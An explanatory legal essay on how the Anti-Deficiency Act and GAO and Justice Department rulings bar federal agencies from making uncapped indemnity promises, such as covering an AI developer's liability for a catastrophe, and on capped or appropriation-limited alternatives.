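# Anti-Deficiency Act limits on open-ended federal indemnity promises

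## How Congress controls what the government may promise to pay

If a federal agency signed a contract promising to cover whatever an AI developer owes after one of its systems causes a catastrophe, the promise would usually not bind the United States. A promise to cover another party's losses or liabilities is called an indemnity. Private companies often indemnify each other, and they can promise money they do not yet have. But a federal official generally may commit only money that Congress has already provided, unless a statute allows the commitment to come first. This limit rests on one sentence of the Constitution, and the Anti-Deficiency Act, whose oldest provisions date from 1870, prohibits individual officials from exceeding it.

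### From the Constitution to a Treasury payment

The Appropriations Clause (Article I, section 9, clause 7) allows money to leave the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law." This rule applies regardless of how much money the Treasury holds or what an official has said. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a man relied on mistaken government advice, earned more than the law allowed, and lost six months of benefits. The Supreme Court held that the advice could not entitle him to a payment that no statute authorized.

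Congress has a great deal of freedom in how it appropriates money. The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Each year, without needing renewal by Congress, the Bureau draws what its director thinks reasonably necessary from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap that was about $734 million in fiscal year 2022. Trade associations for payday lenders argued that funding so open-ended in time and amount was not an appropriation. The Court held that it was, because an appropriation is a law that authorizes spending from an identified source of public money for designated purposes. It noted that the First Congress had let the Customs Service and the Post Office fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected. The Court did not have to rule on funding without a cap, but its reasoning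 suggests that the Constitution is no great obstacle to a federal indemnity that Congress wants to fund. Legal problems arise when an agency tries to give an indemnity on its own.

A Congressional Research Service report on government shutdowns describes federal spending as a sequence of three steps. Congress first makes an appropriation and sets its purpose, period and amount. The amount may be a stated sum or an indefinite one, such as "such sums as may be necessary." The agency then incurs an obligation, which is a legal commitment that will require payment or may come to require it because of events outside the government's control. Payment comes last, sometimes years later. A one-year appropriation can support new commitments only during its year, but the agency may use it to pay those commitments for five more fiscal years.

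The Anti-Deficiency Act applies when an agency incurs an obligation, even if the agency has not recorded it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, considered when an obligation arises in a 2003 decision on the AmeriCorps volunteer program, which it recounts in *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006). The agency that ran the program had approved a set number of volunteers in its grants to state bodies, and each volunteer who finished a term would earn an education benefit. The agency did not record the benefits as obligations when it made the grants. GAO decided that the agency had still incurred them at that point, because other people could then enroll the volunteers and the agency could not refuse to pay the benefits.

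### The two prohibitions

Section 1341(a)(1) of title 31 of the U.S. Code contains the Act's main prohibitions. Subparagraph (A) bars an officer from spending or committing more than the amount available in an appropriation. Subparagraph (B) bars an officer from involving the government in a contract or obligation to pay money "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law." GAO decided in 1955 that an agency breaks the first rule if it accepts a $40,000 offer for telephone equipment with $20,000 left in the account. An agency breaks both rules if it covers this year's shortfall by committing next year's budget before Congress has passed it.

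In either case the officer breaks the law by making the commitment, whether or not a payment ever falls due. GAO notes that a household can sign a thirty-year mortgage against future salary, but an agency needs the money, or a statute permitting the commitment, on the day it signs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for airlines, but made the supporting funds available only once the President had sent Congress a formal emergency request. The White House budget office released the funds, and the board in charge committed them, before the President had sent the request. GAO found that both had violated the Act, even though everyone expected the money to become available.

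An agency also may not charge a commitment to an account just because it has a balance. The Justice Department's *Applicability of the Antideficiency Act to a Violation of a Condition* (2001) interprets "available" to mean legally usable for the purpose at hand as well as unspent. Under this reading, the amount available for something the appropriations act forbids is zero, so an officer who spends money on it has exceeded that amount, however much remains in the account.

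A federal indemnity therefore depends almost entirely on the words "unless authorized by law." In the older text, they appear only in the second prohibition. The present version of section 1341 opens with an exception for "any other provision of law," so a statute can lift either prohibition. Such statutes are uncommon. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law that gives an agency a task is not enough, even if the task is mandatory. The law must expressly let the agency make commitments whether or not it has the money to meet them, a power known as contract authority. On this view, an agency with a general mandate to promote safe AI could not treat that mandate as permission to insure the industry.

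A second statute, the Adequacy of Appropriations Act, bars any federal contract or purchase unless a law authorizes it or an appropriation is "adequate to its fulfillment." It is now section 6301 of title 41 (U.S. Code, *Authorization requirement*) and descends from section 3732 of the Revised Statutes, a nineteenth-century compilation of federal law (U.S. Code, *No contracts or purchases unless authorized or under adequate appropriation*, 1994). It exempts military necessities such as clothing, fuel and medical supplies, up to the needs of the current year. A contract that exceeds its appropriation violates both this statute and the Anti-Deficiency Act. The two differ slightly, though lawyers often treat them as one rule. A contract may have adequate funds when signed and still lead to a violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act later if its cost rises past what the agency has.

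Congress adopted these limits out of frustration with agencies that overspent. In the years after the Civil War, some agencies would spend a whole year's appropriation in a few months, keep making commitments, and then ask for more. By then the suppliers had done their work and had at least a moral claim to payment, so Congress usually paid. GAO calls such a commitment a coercive deficiency. Congress first responded with the 1870 law. In 1884, temporary workers at the Interior Department's Indian Office took their claim to Congress because the office had no funds to pay them. Congress paid the claim and then restricted agencies' use of "voluntary" labor. Amendments in 1905 and 1906 tightened the limits on obligations and required agencies to spread certain appropriations over the year. Congress rewrote the core prohibitions in 1950 and moved them to their present place in 1982 without intending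 to change their meaning.

An unfunded promise to pay for a catastrophe would put Congress in much the same position as the suppliers' bills did. The harm would already have happened, a company would have a signed contract, and Congress would have to either appropriate the money or break the government's promise.

### Why an indemnity counts before anything goes wrong

The Anti-Deficiency Act applies to an open-ended indemnity even though the government may never have to pay anything under it. In *The Anti-Deficiency Act Implications of Consent by Government Employees* (2012), the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that gives legal opinions to the executive branch, considered a Commerce Department employee who wanted free photographs from a website. To register, the employee ticked a box accepting terms of use that required the user to cover all losses, damages and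 attorneys' fees the website suffered because of that use. If valid, this clause would have exposed the Treasury to a bill of any size if someone had sued the website over what the department did with the photographs.

Open-ended indemnities are a problem because the definition of an obligation includes duties that may become debts through events the government does not control. GAO's decisions on supply contracts show how much this control matters. In 1967, GAO considered an Air Force contract for generators with a minimum and a maximum quantity. The Air Force needed funds only for the minimum when it signed, because any further order was its own choice. In 1962, GAO had rejected a three-year contract for servicing aircraft on Wake Island, for which the Air Force had only one year of funding. The Air Force argued that it owed nothing until it requested maintenance. GAO answered that planes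 would land and need servicing, so the Air Force had no real choice.

An indemnity gives the government less control than either contract did. The government learns that it has to pay only after someone sues the website or a company's AI system causes a disaster, and by then it can't avoid the bill by declining to place an order. The officer therefore needs to ask before signing whether an appropriation would cover the bill. If the indemnity has a fixed maximum, the officer can at least compare that amount with the appropriation. This comparison is impossible for an open-ended indemnity, which has no maximum anyone can work out at the start, so GAO has long treated such clauses as unlawful unless a statute authorizes them.

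OLC's opinion also dealt with a second employee, who had paid for a video-streaming service with a government purchase card and accepted a similar clause. It held the clause unenforceable against the United States in both cases, but found that only the second employee's conduct could violate the Act, because a cardholder has authority to make contracts for the government. The employee who downloaded the photographs had no such authority and so could not create an obligation. This distinction is slightly awkward, because if no court would enforce the clause, it is hard to see what liability the cardholder created either. It also means that a contracting officer who signs an unlimited indemnity breaks the law by making a promise that the company receiving it cannot enforce.

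### Penalties on paper and in practice

An agency head who finds a violation must report it immediately to the President and Congress and send a copy to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO. The officer responsible faces discipline, which can include suspension without pay or removal. A knowing and willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. GAO received nine reports in fiscal year 2025, including two from the Agriculture Department and others from the National Science Foundation and the Export-Import Bank.

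No one appears ever to have been prosecuted under the Act's criminal provision. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, cites GAO for this in a primer on the Act, and Roll Call's *Spending law unenforceable if the president wants to violate it* (2025) cites legal experts who said the government had never imposed a criminal penalty. The Forum counted eight federal employees suspended or removed from their jobs since 2005. It suggests that the threat of prosecution still improves compliance, and quotes an Internal Revenue Service employee who testified to taking the Act very seriously because of that threat. One deposition is weak evidence, but a career contracting officer would plausibly hesitate to risk a felony charge for a contractor's benefit.

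A President's appointees have less to fear from the Anti-Deficiency Act's penalties, since the same administration would have to discipline or prosecute them. The Pentagon used research and procurement money to pay troops during the 2025 shutdown, and the administration defended this as lawful. In Roll Call's coverage, David Super, a budget-law scholar at Georgetown, said that private lawsuits to enforce the Act are untested and that he expected the Supreme Court to be skeptical of them. If an administration decided to sign an unlimited indemnity for an AI company, the penalties would probably not stop it, but the company would have difficulty when it tried to collect.

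### Who decides what the Act means

In *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, Bagenstos (2026) traces the field's rules of interpretation largely to GAO and executive branch lawyers, with courts mostly confirming what those lawyers had already settled. Judges see few of these disputes, partly because plaintiffs often cannot show that an unlawful spending decision harmed them personally.

GAO and the executive branch disagree about whose reading of the law prevails. GAO regards the Comptroller General's decisions as conclusive on the executive branch, citing section 3526(d) of title 31, though it accepts that agencies have to carry them out. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) rejected this view in *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991), which concerned personal liability for unlawful payments. OLC relied on *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986),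 in which the Supreme Court reasoned that Congress can remove the Comptroller General, that interpreting a statute in order to carry it out is executive work, and that an agent of Congress may not do executive work. OLC concluded that the Comptroller General's interpretations of the law cannot bind executive officials, who must follow the Attorney General's if the two conflict. It repeated this to general counsels across the executive branch in a 2005 memorandum, *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases*.

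For a long time the disagreement was mostly theoretical. Over the twelve years from Barack Obama's second term through Joe Biden's, agencies asked for 52 of the 126 appropriations decisions that a team writing for Brookings examined, even though OLC had told them the answers were only advisory. The disagreement has since become a practical matter. In September 2019 GAO said it would notify Congress whenever an agency failed to report a violation that GAO had found. Six weeks later the White House budget office told agencies that GAO's findings did not oblige them to report anything, according to Government Executive's *White House Tells Agencies They Can Ignore Legal Decisions on Spending Violations* (2019). In 2026 the same office complained that its earlier guidance had "overly deferred" to GAO, although that guidance concerned accounting controls, as Nextgov reported in *Vought takes aim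 at GAO in new guidance* (2026). *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) found that, by July 2026, no agency had asked GAO for a formal decision since Donald Trump returned to office.

GAO and the Justice Department disagree about the Act's reach, but this does little to help a company that wants an unlimited indemnity. The department thinks that violating a spending restriction violates the Act only if the restriction is in the law that provides the money, while GAO would count restrictions in any statute. On open-ended indemnities, however, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) adopted GAO's rule, citing *Hercules v. United States* (1996), a Supreme Court decision that had relied on the same line of GAO rulings. OLC could change its mind, and executive officials would then follow the new opinion, but a court hearing the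 company's claim for payment would not have to.

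## Why an unlimited indemnity clause is unlawful

An unlimited indemnity commits the government when an officer signs it, and the officer can't show that any definite appropriation would cover a bill of unknown size. Federal accounting officials already reasoned this way in 1909, when the Secretary of Commerce and Labor asked whether his department could cover a railroad's liability for any accidents while government employees rode its tracks in "velocipede" cars. The Treasury, which then did the work GAO does now, said no. GAO's 1983 decision *Assumption by Government of Contractor Liability to Third Persons* cites the Treasury's explanation that no officer could promise a sum that might exceed the appropriation and was "not capable of definite ascertainment by the terms of the contract." The test was therefore whether the contract let a reader calculate the most the government might owe.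 GAO gave the Interior Department the same answer in 1937 about a wire license involving the Southern Pacific railroad.

### Why a small risk makes no difference

Under the Anti-Deficiency Act, an agency's appropriation must cover the full amount it could owe under an indemnity, however unlikely the loss is. If an agency promises to cover a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion loss, setting aside $1 million is not enough, because it takes on liability for the full $1 billion when it signs. An insurer can take on the same risk by charging a little over $1 million and selling many similar policies.

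GAO applied this rule strictly to a clause that would probably never have cost anything. GAO's *Indemnification of agents and brokers under the National Flood Insurance Act* (1981) recounts that a pool of insurance companies ran the federal flood insurance program until 1977 and covered its sales agents for anything they owed customers because of the pool's mistakes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development then took over the program and gave the agents a narrower promise, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reissued in 1979. The government would pay a court judgment against an agent only if its own billing or policy-issuing errors had caused the harm, it was legally responsible, and the agent had not contributed.

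GAO doubted that a court would enter a judgment against an agent who had done nothing wrong, since an agent is normally liable only for negligence or breach of contract. The clause also did not add to the government's liabilities, because a customer with such a claim could have sued the government directly. GAO still found the clause void because FEMA had no appropriation from which to pay. FEMA's annual funding did not provide for indemnities. The Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation of no fixed amount that pays many court judgments against the United States, did not cover judgments against anyone else. Even if FEMA could have used its flood insurance money, the amount it might owe was indefinite and could have exceeded the money available.

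FEMA had also asked about a broader clause, under which it would pay an agent's legal costs even if the agent won. It took the idea from the Federal Crop Insurance Act of 1980, in which Congress had told the crop insurance agency to give its agents this protection. GAO rejected the clause for FEMA because FEMA had no such statute, and suggested that it ask Congress for similar authority.

Local officers from Virginia and Maryland sometimes helped the U.S. Park Police in national parks, under agreements that said nothing about claims by injured members of the public. Both states had laws requiring police forces that made such agreements to indemnify each other for property damage and personal injury, and their local governments would not sign new agreements without an indemnity clause. The Interior Department's lawyer knew of no claim that had arisen from this cooperation. But in GAO's *U.S.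 Park Police Indemnification Agreement* (1991), the Comptroller General answered that no one could know at signing whether the appropriation would cover an injury, so the Park Police could not agree to the clause unless Congress authorized it.

GAO let the Park Police sign the agreements temporarily while they sought approval from Congress, because the cooperation was important to law enforcement. But the agreements had to limit payment to whatever appropriation was available when a loss occurred.

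These decisions leave little room for an agency to argue that an AI catastrophe is too unlikely to matter. Without a statute authorizing it, an uncapped promise to cover an AI developer's liability would be unlawful even if the agency and the developer both sincerely put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million.

### The contract bar's challenge

For years, federal procurement regulations contained an unlimited indemnity clause that agencies used in cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays a contractor's costs instead of a fixed price. The clause covered third parties' deaths, injuries and property damage to the extent that insurance did not, even if the contractor's negligence caused the harm. It also overrode the contract terms that normally limit what the government will spend.

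In 1982 the Department of Health and Human Services asked GAO whether the clause was lawful, and GAO decided that it violated the Act. Defense regulations contained the same clause, so the decision affected much of federal contracting. The Public Contract Law Section of the American Bar Association asked GAO to reconsider. GAO does not usually take requests from outsiders, but it accepted this one because the section represented so many government contractors. GAO upheld its decision in 1983.

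The lawyers' main complaint was that GAO had upset a forty-year-old practice. They relied on a 1943 decision in which GAO let the Maritime Commission cover accidents itself instead of reimbursing its ship-testing contractors for liability insurance. GAO replied that the Commission could pay no more than the insurance policies would have paid, and no more than its appropriation could cover. The clause in the regulations had neither limit.

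The lawyers also cited two 1941 decisions in which GAO let agencies pay for damage to equipment they had leased from contractors. The government's negligence caused the damage in one case, and the contractor's employees were at fault in the other. GAO answered that the government could never have owed more than the equipment was worth. A clause covering injuries to the public has no such limit. A 1980 decision was harder to explain because GAO had approved an unlimited indemnity for an electric utility. GAO said it had intended this as a very limited exception.

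The bar section accepted that a long line of decisions condemned indemnities of undetermined amount. But it called those decisions "unrelated" and said agencies had no reason to expect them to conflict with decisions that seemed to approve the clause. GAO denied any conflict. It said that, apart from the 1980 case, neither GAO nor its predecessor had ever approved an open-ended indemnity without a statute authorizing it, and it traced the rule back to the railroad velocipede case.

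GAO was probably right about its precedents, but this does not fully answer the complaint. Contractors had signed on terms that government regulations prescribed, and the lawyers warned that withdrawing those terms would destabilize how government and industry divided their risks. GAO's only real reply was that Congress, not the executive branch, should make the exceptions. This matters for AI because, if a clause in the government-wide procurement regulations was void, an agency could not make an unlimited indemnity for AI developers valid by writing it into its own regulations.

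The lawyers argued separately that the clause did not violate the Act on its face. Regulations told contracting officers to obey the law, and agencies had accounting controls to prevent overspending, so an officer using the clause would presumably stay within the appropriation. GAO replied that people do not always follow regulations. Its stronger point was that even an officer who tried to follow them would fail. Accounting controls compare a commitment with a balance, and the officer had no figure for the commitment. GAO asked who could, on the day the contract was signed, set a maximum price on a human life or predict what a court would award for a serious injury.

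In 1982 GAO had suggested keeping the clause but limiting payment to the appropriations available when a loss occurred, with no promise that Congress would provide more. The lawyers criticized this as a "naked promise," since the money might have run out by then, and GAO agreed. It gave the example of a New York militiaman who had been injured while providing guard services to the Army for the Winter Olympics, under a contract with the limited wording. If the accident had happened near the end of the fiscal year, the Army might have had nothing left to pay with. If many militiamen had been injured early in the year, the payments might have used up the money Congress had meant for the Games.

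After the lawyers showed that its compromise was worth little to contractors, GAO took a stricter position than it had in 1982. It tentatively held that agencies should not give open-ended indemnities, even with the limiting words, unless a statute authorized them. By the time of the Park Police decision, GAO described this as its current view.

### The exception for electric utilities

The 1980 decision concerned the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys electricity for other agencies. GSA had bought power for many years under a utility's tariff, its standard terms for customers, which included an indemnity. When the utility offered GSA a better individual contract, GSA tried to have the indemnity removed, in keeping with GAO's earlier decisions. The utility refused, and GSA had no other source of power.

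GAO let GSA agree to the indemnity because the utility's tariff required it and did not discriminate against the government, no one else could supply the electricity, and the risk of a loss was remote. GAO told GSA to inform Congress because a claim could still exceed the available appropriations. It also warned that the decision was not a precedent.

This decision is hard to reconcile with the others. A year later, a remote risk was not enough to make the flood insurance clause lawful, and the GSA contract involved the same kind of unknown liability. GAO was most likely unwilling to tell the government to do without electricity.

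In January 1981, GAO refused to extend the exception to an agreement between the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, and the Potomac Electric Power Company (PEPCO). PEPCO was to install and test equipment for monitoring electricity use, and the Architect wanted to accept a similar indemnity. GAO refused because PEPCO had no monopoly on that service. The exception depended on whether the Architect could get someone else to do this particular work, regardless of PEPCO's position in the supply of power.

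An agency that depended on one or two AI companies might try to use the utility exception. Its argument would be strongest for a critical system built around one company's model that no competitor could replace in time. But several companies sell advanced models, and under the PEPCO decision the agency would have to show that none of the others could provide the service it needed. GAO might also be less sympathetic if the agency's own design choices had created the dependence.

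The agency would have even more trouble with GAO's other reasons. The utility applied the same tariff to its customers generally, while an indemnity for AI catastrophes would probably be a special term negotiated between the developer and the government. The risk would also have to be remote. A developer that asks the government to cover catastrophic losses presumably takes them seriously, so it would be odd for the agency to tell GAO that the risk is remote.

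Even an agency whose situation is much closer to the one in the utility decision might not be able to rely on it. The Interior Department's lawyer cited that decision in support of the Park Police. The comparison was fair, because the Park Police could not choose different neighbors, state law required the same clause in every such agreement, and the lawyer knew of no past claims. GAO answered that the utility decision should not serve as precedent and told the Park Police to seek authority from Congress.

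### Employees who click "I agree"

Federal employees can also accept an unlimited indemnity without negotiating. *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012), OLC's opinion on the Commerce Department's photographs and video subscription, explains how the Act applies to employees who do so.

Ordinary contract law determines whether an employee has agreed to a website's terms. Ticking a box usually counts, even if the employee hasn't read the terms. Some websites treat use of the site as acceptance, and courts may enforce their terms if the site gave reasonable notice. An agency therefore can't rule out an agreement just because no one clicked on anything.

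The employee's agreement does not bind the United States, however, unless the employee has actual authority to make contracts for it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the other party takes the risk that the official it deals with lacks authority. OLC therefore found that employees without that authority do not violate the Act, though it called the question difficult. A superior cannot fix the agreement by approving it later, because an authorized official who did so would probably violate the Act.

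OLC also concluded that a contracting officer can violate the Act by accepting an unlimited indemnity clause, even though no court would enforce it. It reasoned that the Act itself makes these promises void, so if a void promise could not be a violation, the Act's penalties would have no effect. It added that a signed contract can create a moral obligation for Congress to pay, which is the coercive deficiency that Congress wanted to prevent.

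Limiting how much an employee may commit does not solve the problem. OLC considered a contracting officer who may commit no more than $10,000. That limit would in effect cap the indemnity at $10,000. The officer might still violate the Act, because the loss could occur in a later year for which Congress had not yet provided money.

An agency that discovers an unlimited indemnity in terms it has accepted has to limit the damage by renegotiating the terms or closing the account. GSA gave agencies similar instructions for social media services after OLC's opinion. In guidance at the time, the White House budget office also told agencies to report a violation if they had signed an open-ended indemnity.

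### The procurement clause that removes such terms

Agencies accept too many online agreements to renegotiate each one, and since 2013 a standard clause in federal contracts has often taken the place of renegotiation. The clause is 52.232-39 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Its codified text, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations*, applies when a product or service comes with a license agreement, terms of service or similar terms that would require the government to indemnify the contractor or anyone else in violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act.

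The government does not have to honor the indemnity, even if an employee clicks "I agree," and the parties treat it as deleted from the agreement. GSA uses a broader version, also titled *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2018), which extends to future fees, penalties, interest and legal costs. The end of GSA's clause, in FindLaw's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations*, exempts payments that a statute expressly authorizes and that agency regulations also specifically authorize.

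The rewrite of the entire FAR that President Trump ordered in 2025 has so far kept the requirement to use the clause. The FAR Council, which is carrying out the rewrite, first published model text that agencies could adopt before any formal rulemaking. It released the text for Part 32, on contract financing, in October 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. The new Part 32 in the *FAR Overhaul* still requires contracting officers to insert clause 52.232-39 "in all solicitations and contracts" and still warns that agreeing to many suppliers' indemnity terms could create a violation. The Department of Commerce (2025), whose employees had prompted OLC's opinion, adopted the new text for FAR Parts 1 through 53, effective January 15, 2026.

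The Council is now turning the model text into formal rules. By late September 2026 it had begun eight of the twelve rulemakings it planned, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Part 32 was not in that round or among the parts covered in June, which Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) lists. The clause may get a new number, because the Council was considering moving every clause to a new subpart with numbers beginning with 52.4, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

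The terms of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' AI models, contain a good example of what the clause removes. Users must cover the company, its suppliers and its affiliates against claims, losses and attorneys' fees arising from their use of the service, with no stated maximum. ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* quotes the provision and describes such clauses as standard in digital service agreements.

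Suppose an agency bought access to OpenRouter under a contract containing clause 52.232-39, and someone then sued the company over something the agency had done with a model. OpenRouter could not use its indemnity clause to make the agency cover the cost. The rest of its terms would still apply, so it would have to provide the service while bearing a risk that its terms had assigned to the customer. The official who accepted the terms probably would not have violated the Anti-Deficiency Act, because accepting them did not commit the government to the indemnity.

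The clause covers license agreements and similar documents that come with a purchase, so it is less useful against an indemnity that an agency gives deliberately. If an AI company negotiated an unlimited indemnity into the main contract, the Anti-Deficiency Act itself would prohibit it, and the contracting officer who signed the contract would have violated the Act. A free account may involve no procurement contract that could include the clause. The outcome would then depend on OLC's distinction between employees who can make contracts and those who cannot.

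The exception applies only if a law authorizes the indemnity and the agency's regulations specifically allow it. Even if Congress let an agency indemnify AI companies, a developer relying on an indemnity in its standard terms could still lose it if the agency had not issued such regulations.

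## Capped indemnities and promises subject to appropriations

An agency without a statute authorizing an unlimited indemnity can still try to promise something narrower. It might cap the amount, agree to pay only from whatever is left in its account when a loss happens, or make payment depend on a later vote of Congress. It might also promise only to help pay for an insurance policy. For decades GAO accepted both caps and clauses that limited payment to the money left in the account. In 2018 it made caps harder to use and told agencies to stop using clauses that relied on the remaining balance.

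### What the appropriation is for

These wordings help only if the agency has an appropriation that it may spend on an indemnity. Appropriations rarely mention indemnities, so the agency usually has to argue that the promise is a "necessary expense" of something Congress did fund. GAO judges this case by case and gives agencies broad discretion, but it has rejected some indemnities. In 1963 it let the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) cover damage to aircraft it rented, because Congress had given the FAA money to hire aircraft and the risk of damage came with hiring them. In 1958 it rejected an indemnity for a private facility that provided training for an agency, because it did not think the indemnity was a necessary expense under the law that authorized the training.

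A company that sells to both the government and the public raises a further problem, a version of which GAO addressed in a 1975 decision on contractors' property (54 Comp. Gen. 824). An agency could assume the risk of loss for equipment used only on government work if it judged this to be in the government's interest, but not for equipment used only on commercial work. If the contractor used the same equipment for both, the agency had to exclude the commercial part wherever it could separate the two. GAO made an exception for a contractor with so little commercial work that the government was in effect paying its whole insurance premium anyway.

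Most large AI developers do a lot of commercial work. If an agency bought a model for its analysts, it could plausibly argue that covering harm from their use of the model was a cost of the purchase. That argument would be much weaker for harm the model caused while serving the developer's other customers, and a catastrophe could just as easily begin with those customers' use.

### Limits set by property or by the money left

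In the 1963 FAA decision, the contract did not need a dollar limit because the FAA could never owe more than the fair market value of each plane it leased. Owners who leased planes to the FAA normally insured them and included the cost in the rent. To lower the rent, the FAA proposed to return each plane in as good condition as it had received it, even if the damage came from an "act of God" and the FAA had done nothing wrong. In 1968 GAO reasoned the same way about buses that the government had hired to take draft registrants to their physical examinations. The government could agree to pay for damage the registrants caused because it could lose no more than the buses were worth.

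The Transportation Department still had a similar arrangement in early 2025. Under its standard lease clause, the government pays the fair market value of a plane that is lost or beyond repair (reproduced in FindLaw's *Loss of or Damage to Leased Aircraft*, 1997).

GAO also decided in 1963 that the FAA could not record this risk as an obligation until a plane was lost or damaged, because it considered the loss too uncertain before then. An agency with $10 million could therefore have leased ten planes worth $10 million each, since each lease would have looked affordable on its own. If two of the planes had crashed, the agency would not have had enough money to pay for both.

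Agencies used language from the 1975 decision to limit indemnities for injuries to the public and for damage to property too valuable to reserve funds for. The language restricted payment to the appropriations available at the time of the loss, with no promise of more. GAO recommended it again in 1982.

The Lake Placid contract used this wording. The federal government agreed to reimburse New York for disability, medical and death benefits that the state paid to militia members who helped at the 1980 Winter Olympics. On February 3, 1980, a car struck and severely injured one of them, Specialist Eric LaJuene. A state board awarded him a disability pension, and New York asked the Army for $182,442.62, the total of the monthly payments it expected to make until 2027. In GAO's *Reimbursement of State of New York Under Olympic Support Contract* (1982), the Comptroller General found the clause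 valid but told the Army to pay only the present value of the pension, because New York would have the use of the money until each payment was due.

Congress had provided $10 million that year for the Defense Department's support of the Games, so the Army could easily afford one pension. But the Army had recorded no obligation for it until the state's revised claim arrived in August. GAO said the Army should have recorded an estimate as soon as it learned of the injury. The Army's liability had become fixed on the day of the accident, and it could have spent the rest of the $10 million before the claim arrived.

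Companies with any bargaining power had good reason to refuse this clause. When GSA was negotiating with electric utilities, it told GAO that the utilities would find such a limit unacceptable because they would have no real assurance of protection against a large personal injury award.

The Justice Department set stricter conditions in a 1984 OLC opinion, *Indemnification Agreements and the Anti-Deficiency Act*. OLC required a cap on the amount as well as a limit to available funds. It also measured those funds when payment fell due, while GAO had measured them at the time of the loss. The timing could matter a great deal after a catastrophe, because lawsuits might take years and the agency could spend its balance before a court decided what the developer owed.

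OLC also concluded that an agency may not indemnify contractors for claims arising from their own negligence. This would exclude much of what an AI developer would want the government to cover, because negligence is one of the most likely grounds for victims' lawsuits.

### Project Stormfury

Project Stormfury, a research program run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. In 1980 NOAA wanted to carry out experiments off the coast of Australia, and Australia asked the United States to cover all resulting damage. Both sides thought an accident was unlikely. Virtually all the storms suitable for seeding would die out far from land, and anyone who suffered damage would have trouble proving that the seeding had caused it.

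The State Department, which was negotiating the agreement, knew that an unlimited promise would violate the Anti-Deficiency Act, so it asked GAO about weaker promises. The United States might pay a percentage of the damages, either without limit or up to a fixed maximum. It might also let an outside arbitrator settle disputes and pay what the arbitrator awarded. In every version, payment would depend on Congress appropriating money for that specific purpose.

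In GAO's *Project Stormfury* (1980), the Comptroller General rejected all of these proposals. He conceded that they did not break the letter of the Act, because the United States would owe nothing unless Congress chose to pay. But he thought they violated its spirit, because refusing to pay after a disaster in Australia would harm relations with an ally, which left Congress little real choice. He therefore called the promise a coercive deficiency. Setting a maximum did not help, because NOAA would still have to ask Congress for the money afterwards.

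The State Department also described an agreement between another American agency and its Australian counterpart. The Australian side would buy insurance worth 10 million Australian dollars, and the two governments would each pay half of any liability above that. Their shares had no limit but depended on appropriations. GAO found a coercive deficiency in this arrangement too.

The proposals looked similar to the Olympics clause, but Australia would have been relying on a future appropriation from the start, whereas New York had agreed that Congress would owe it nothing more if the existing appropriation ran out.

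GAO's argument here is weaker than its usual one. The Act carries criminal penalties, and an officer who violated only its spirit would have a reasonable defense. Congress later chose a similar structure for space launches, making the government's payments depend on future appropriations. It's also unclear how much pressure such a promise adds on Congress. If an AI disaster injured thousands of people, Congress would probably face strong demands for relief even if no agency had signed anything. But a signed promise would direct some of that pressure toward paying the developer's liabilities, which Congress might otherwise have left to the developer's shareholders and insurers.

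The State Department asked whether Congress could approve the promise in the supplemental spending bill that NOAA was expecting to request. GAO said Congress could do so by giving NOAA contract authority, but that a member might object to making new law in a spending bill. The authority would also affect the budget even if the government never paid anything. Because a disaster could be very large, the amount Congress would have to authorize might be prohibitive.

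GAO accepted that a mandate can help show which expenses are necessary. But NOAA's general mandate to carry out international programs was not enough by itself for GAO to infer a power to pay claims that the United States did not otherwise owe.

The only arrangement GAO approved was for NOAA to pay part of the premium on a private insurance policy that protected Australia. The government normally bears its own risks instead of insuring against them, but GAO had explained in an older decision on aircraft insurance that this practice is a matter of policy, not law. An agency could sometimes buy insurance if that saved money or secured a service it could not otherwise get.

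The Stormfury policy was easier to justify because it would protect Australia, and the premium was the price Australia charged for taking part. NOAA could therefore pay its share from the project's appropriation, as long as the agreement stated that the United States would owe no more than that.

### The 2018 opinion on office leases

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, leased offices in four cities. In 2015, members of Congress asked GAO to examine the leases. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2018), part of GAO's answer, covers clauses in which the CFTC had agreed to pay amounts it did not control.

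Some of these clauses capped what the CFTC owed. Part of its Washington rent moved with the Consumer Price Index, up to an annual cap. In Kansas City, it paid a share of the landlord's operating costs, up to 5 percent of its base rent. But in New York, Washington and Chicago, it had agreed to pay its share of the building's property taxes and operating costs without a cap. These three leases also contained unlimited indemnities. The CFTC had to cover the New York landlord's uninsured losses from the CFTC's negligence or breach of the lease, claims arising from construction in its Washington offices, and claims over accidents in its Chicago space.

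GAO found that the CFTC had violated the Anti-Deficiency Act by agreeing to the uncapped clauses, and told it to report the violations. These included the clauses on taxes and operating costs as well as the indemnities, even though a share of a building's tax bill is unlikely to ruin an agency. The CFTC did not control how much it would owe, the leases did not set a maximum, and no statute authorized the clauses. In 2009, GAO had taken a similar view of an agreement between two agencies for identification cards, because it specified neither a price nor how long it would last.

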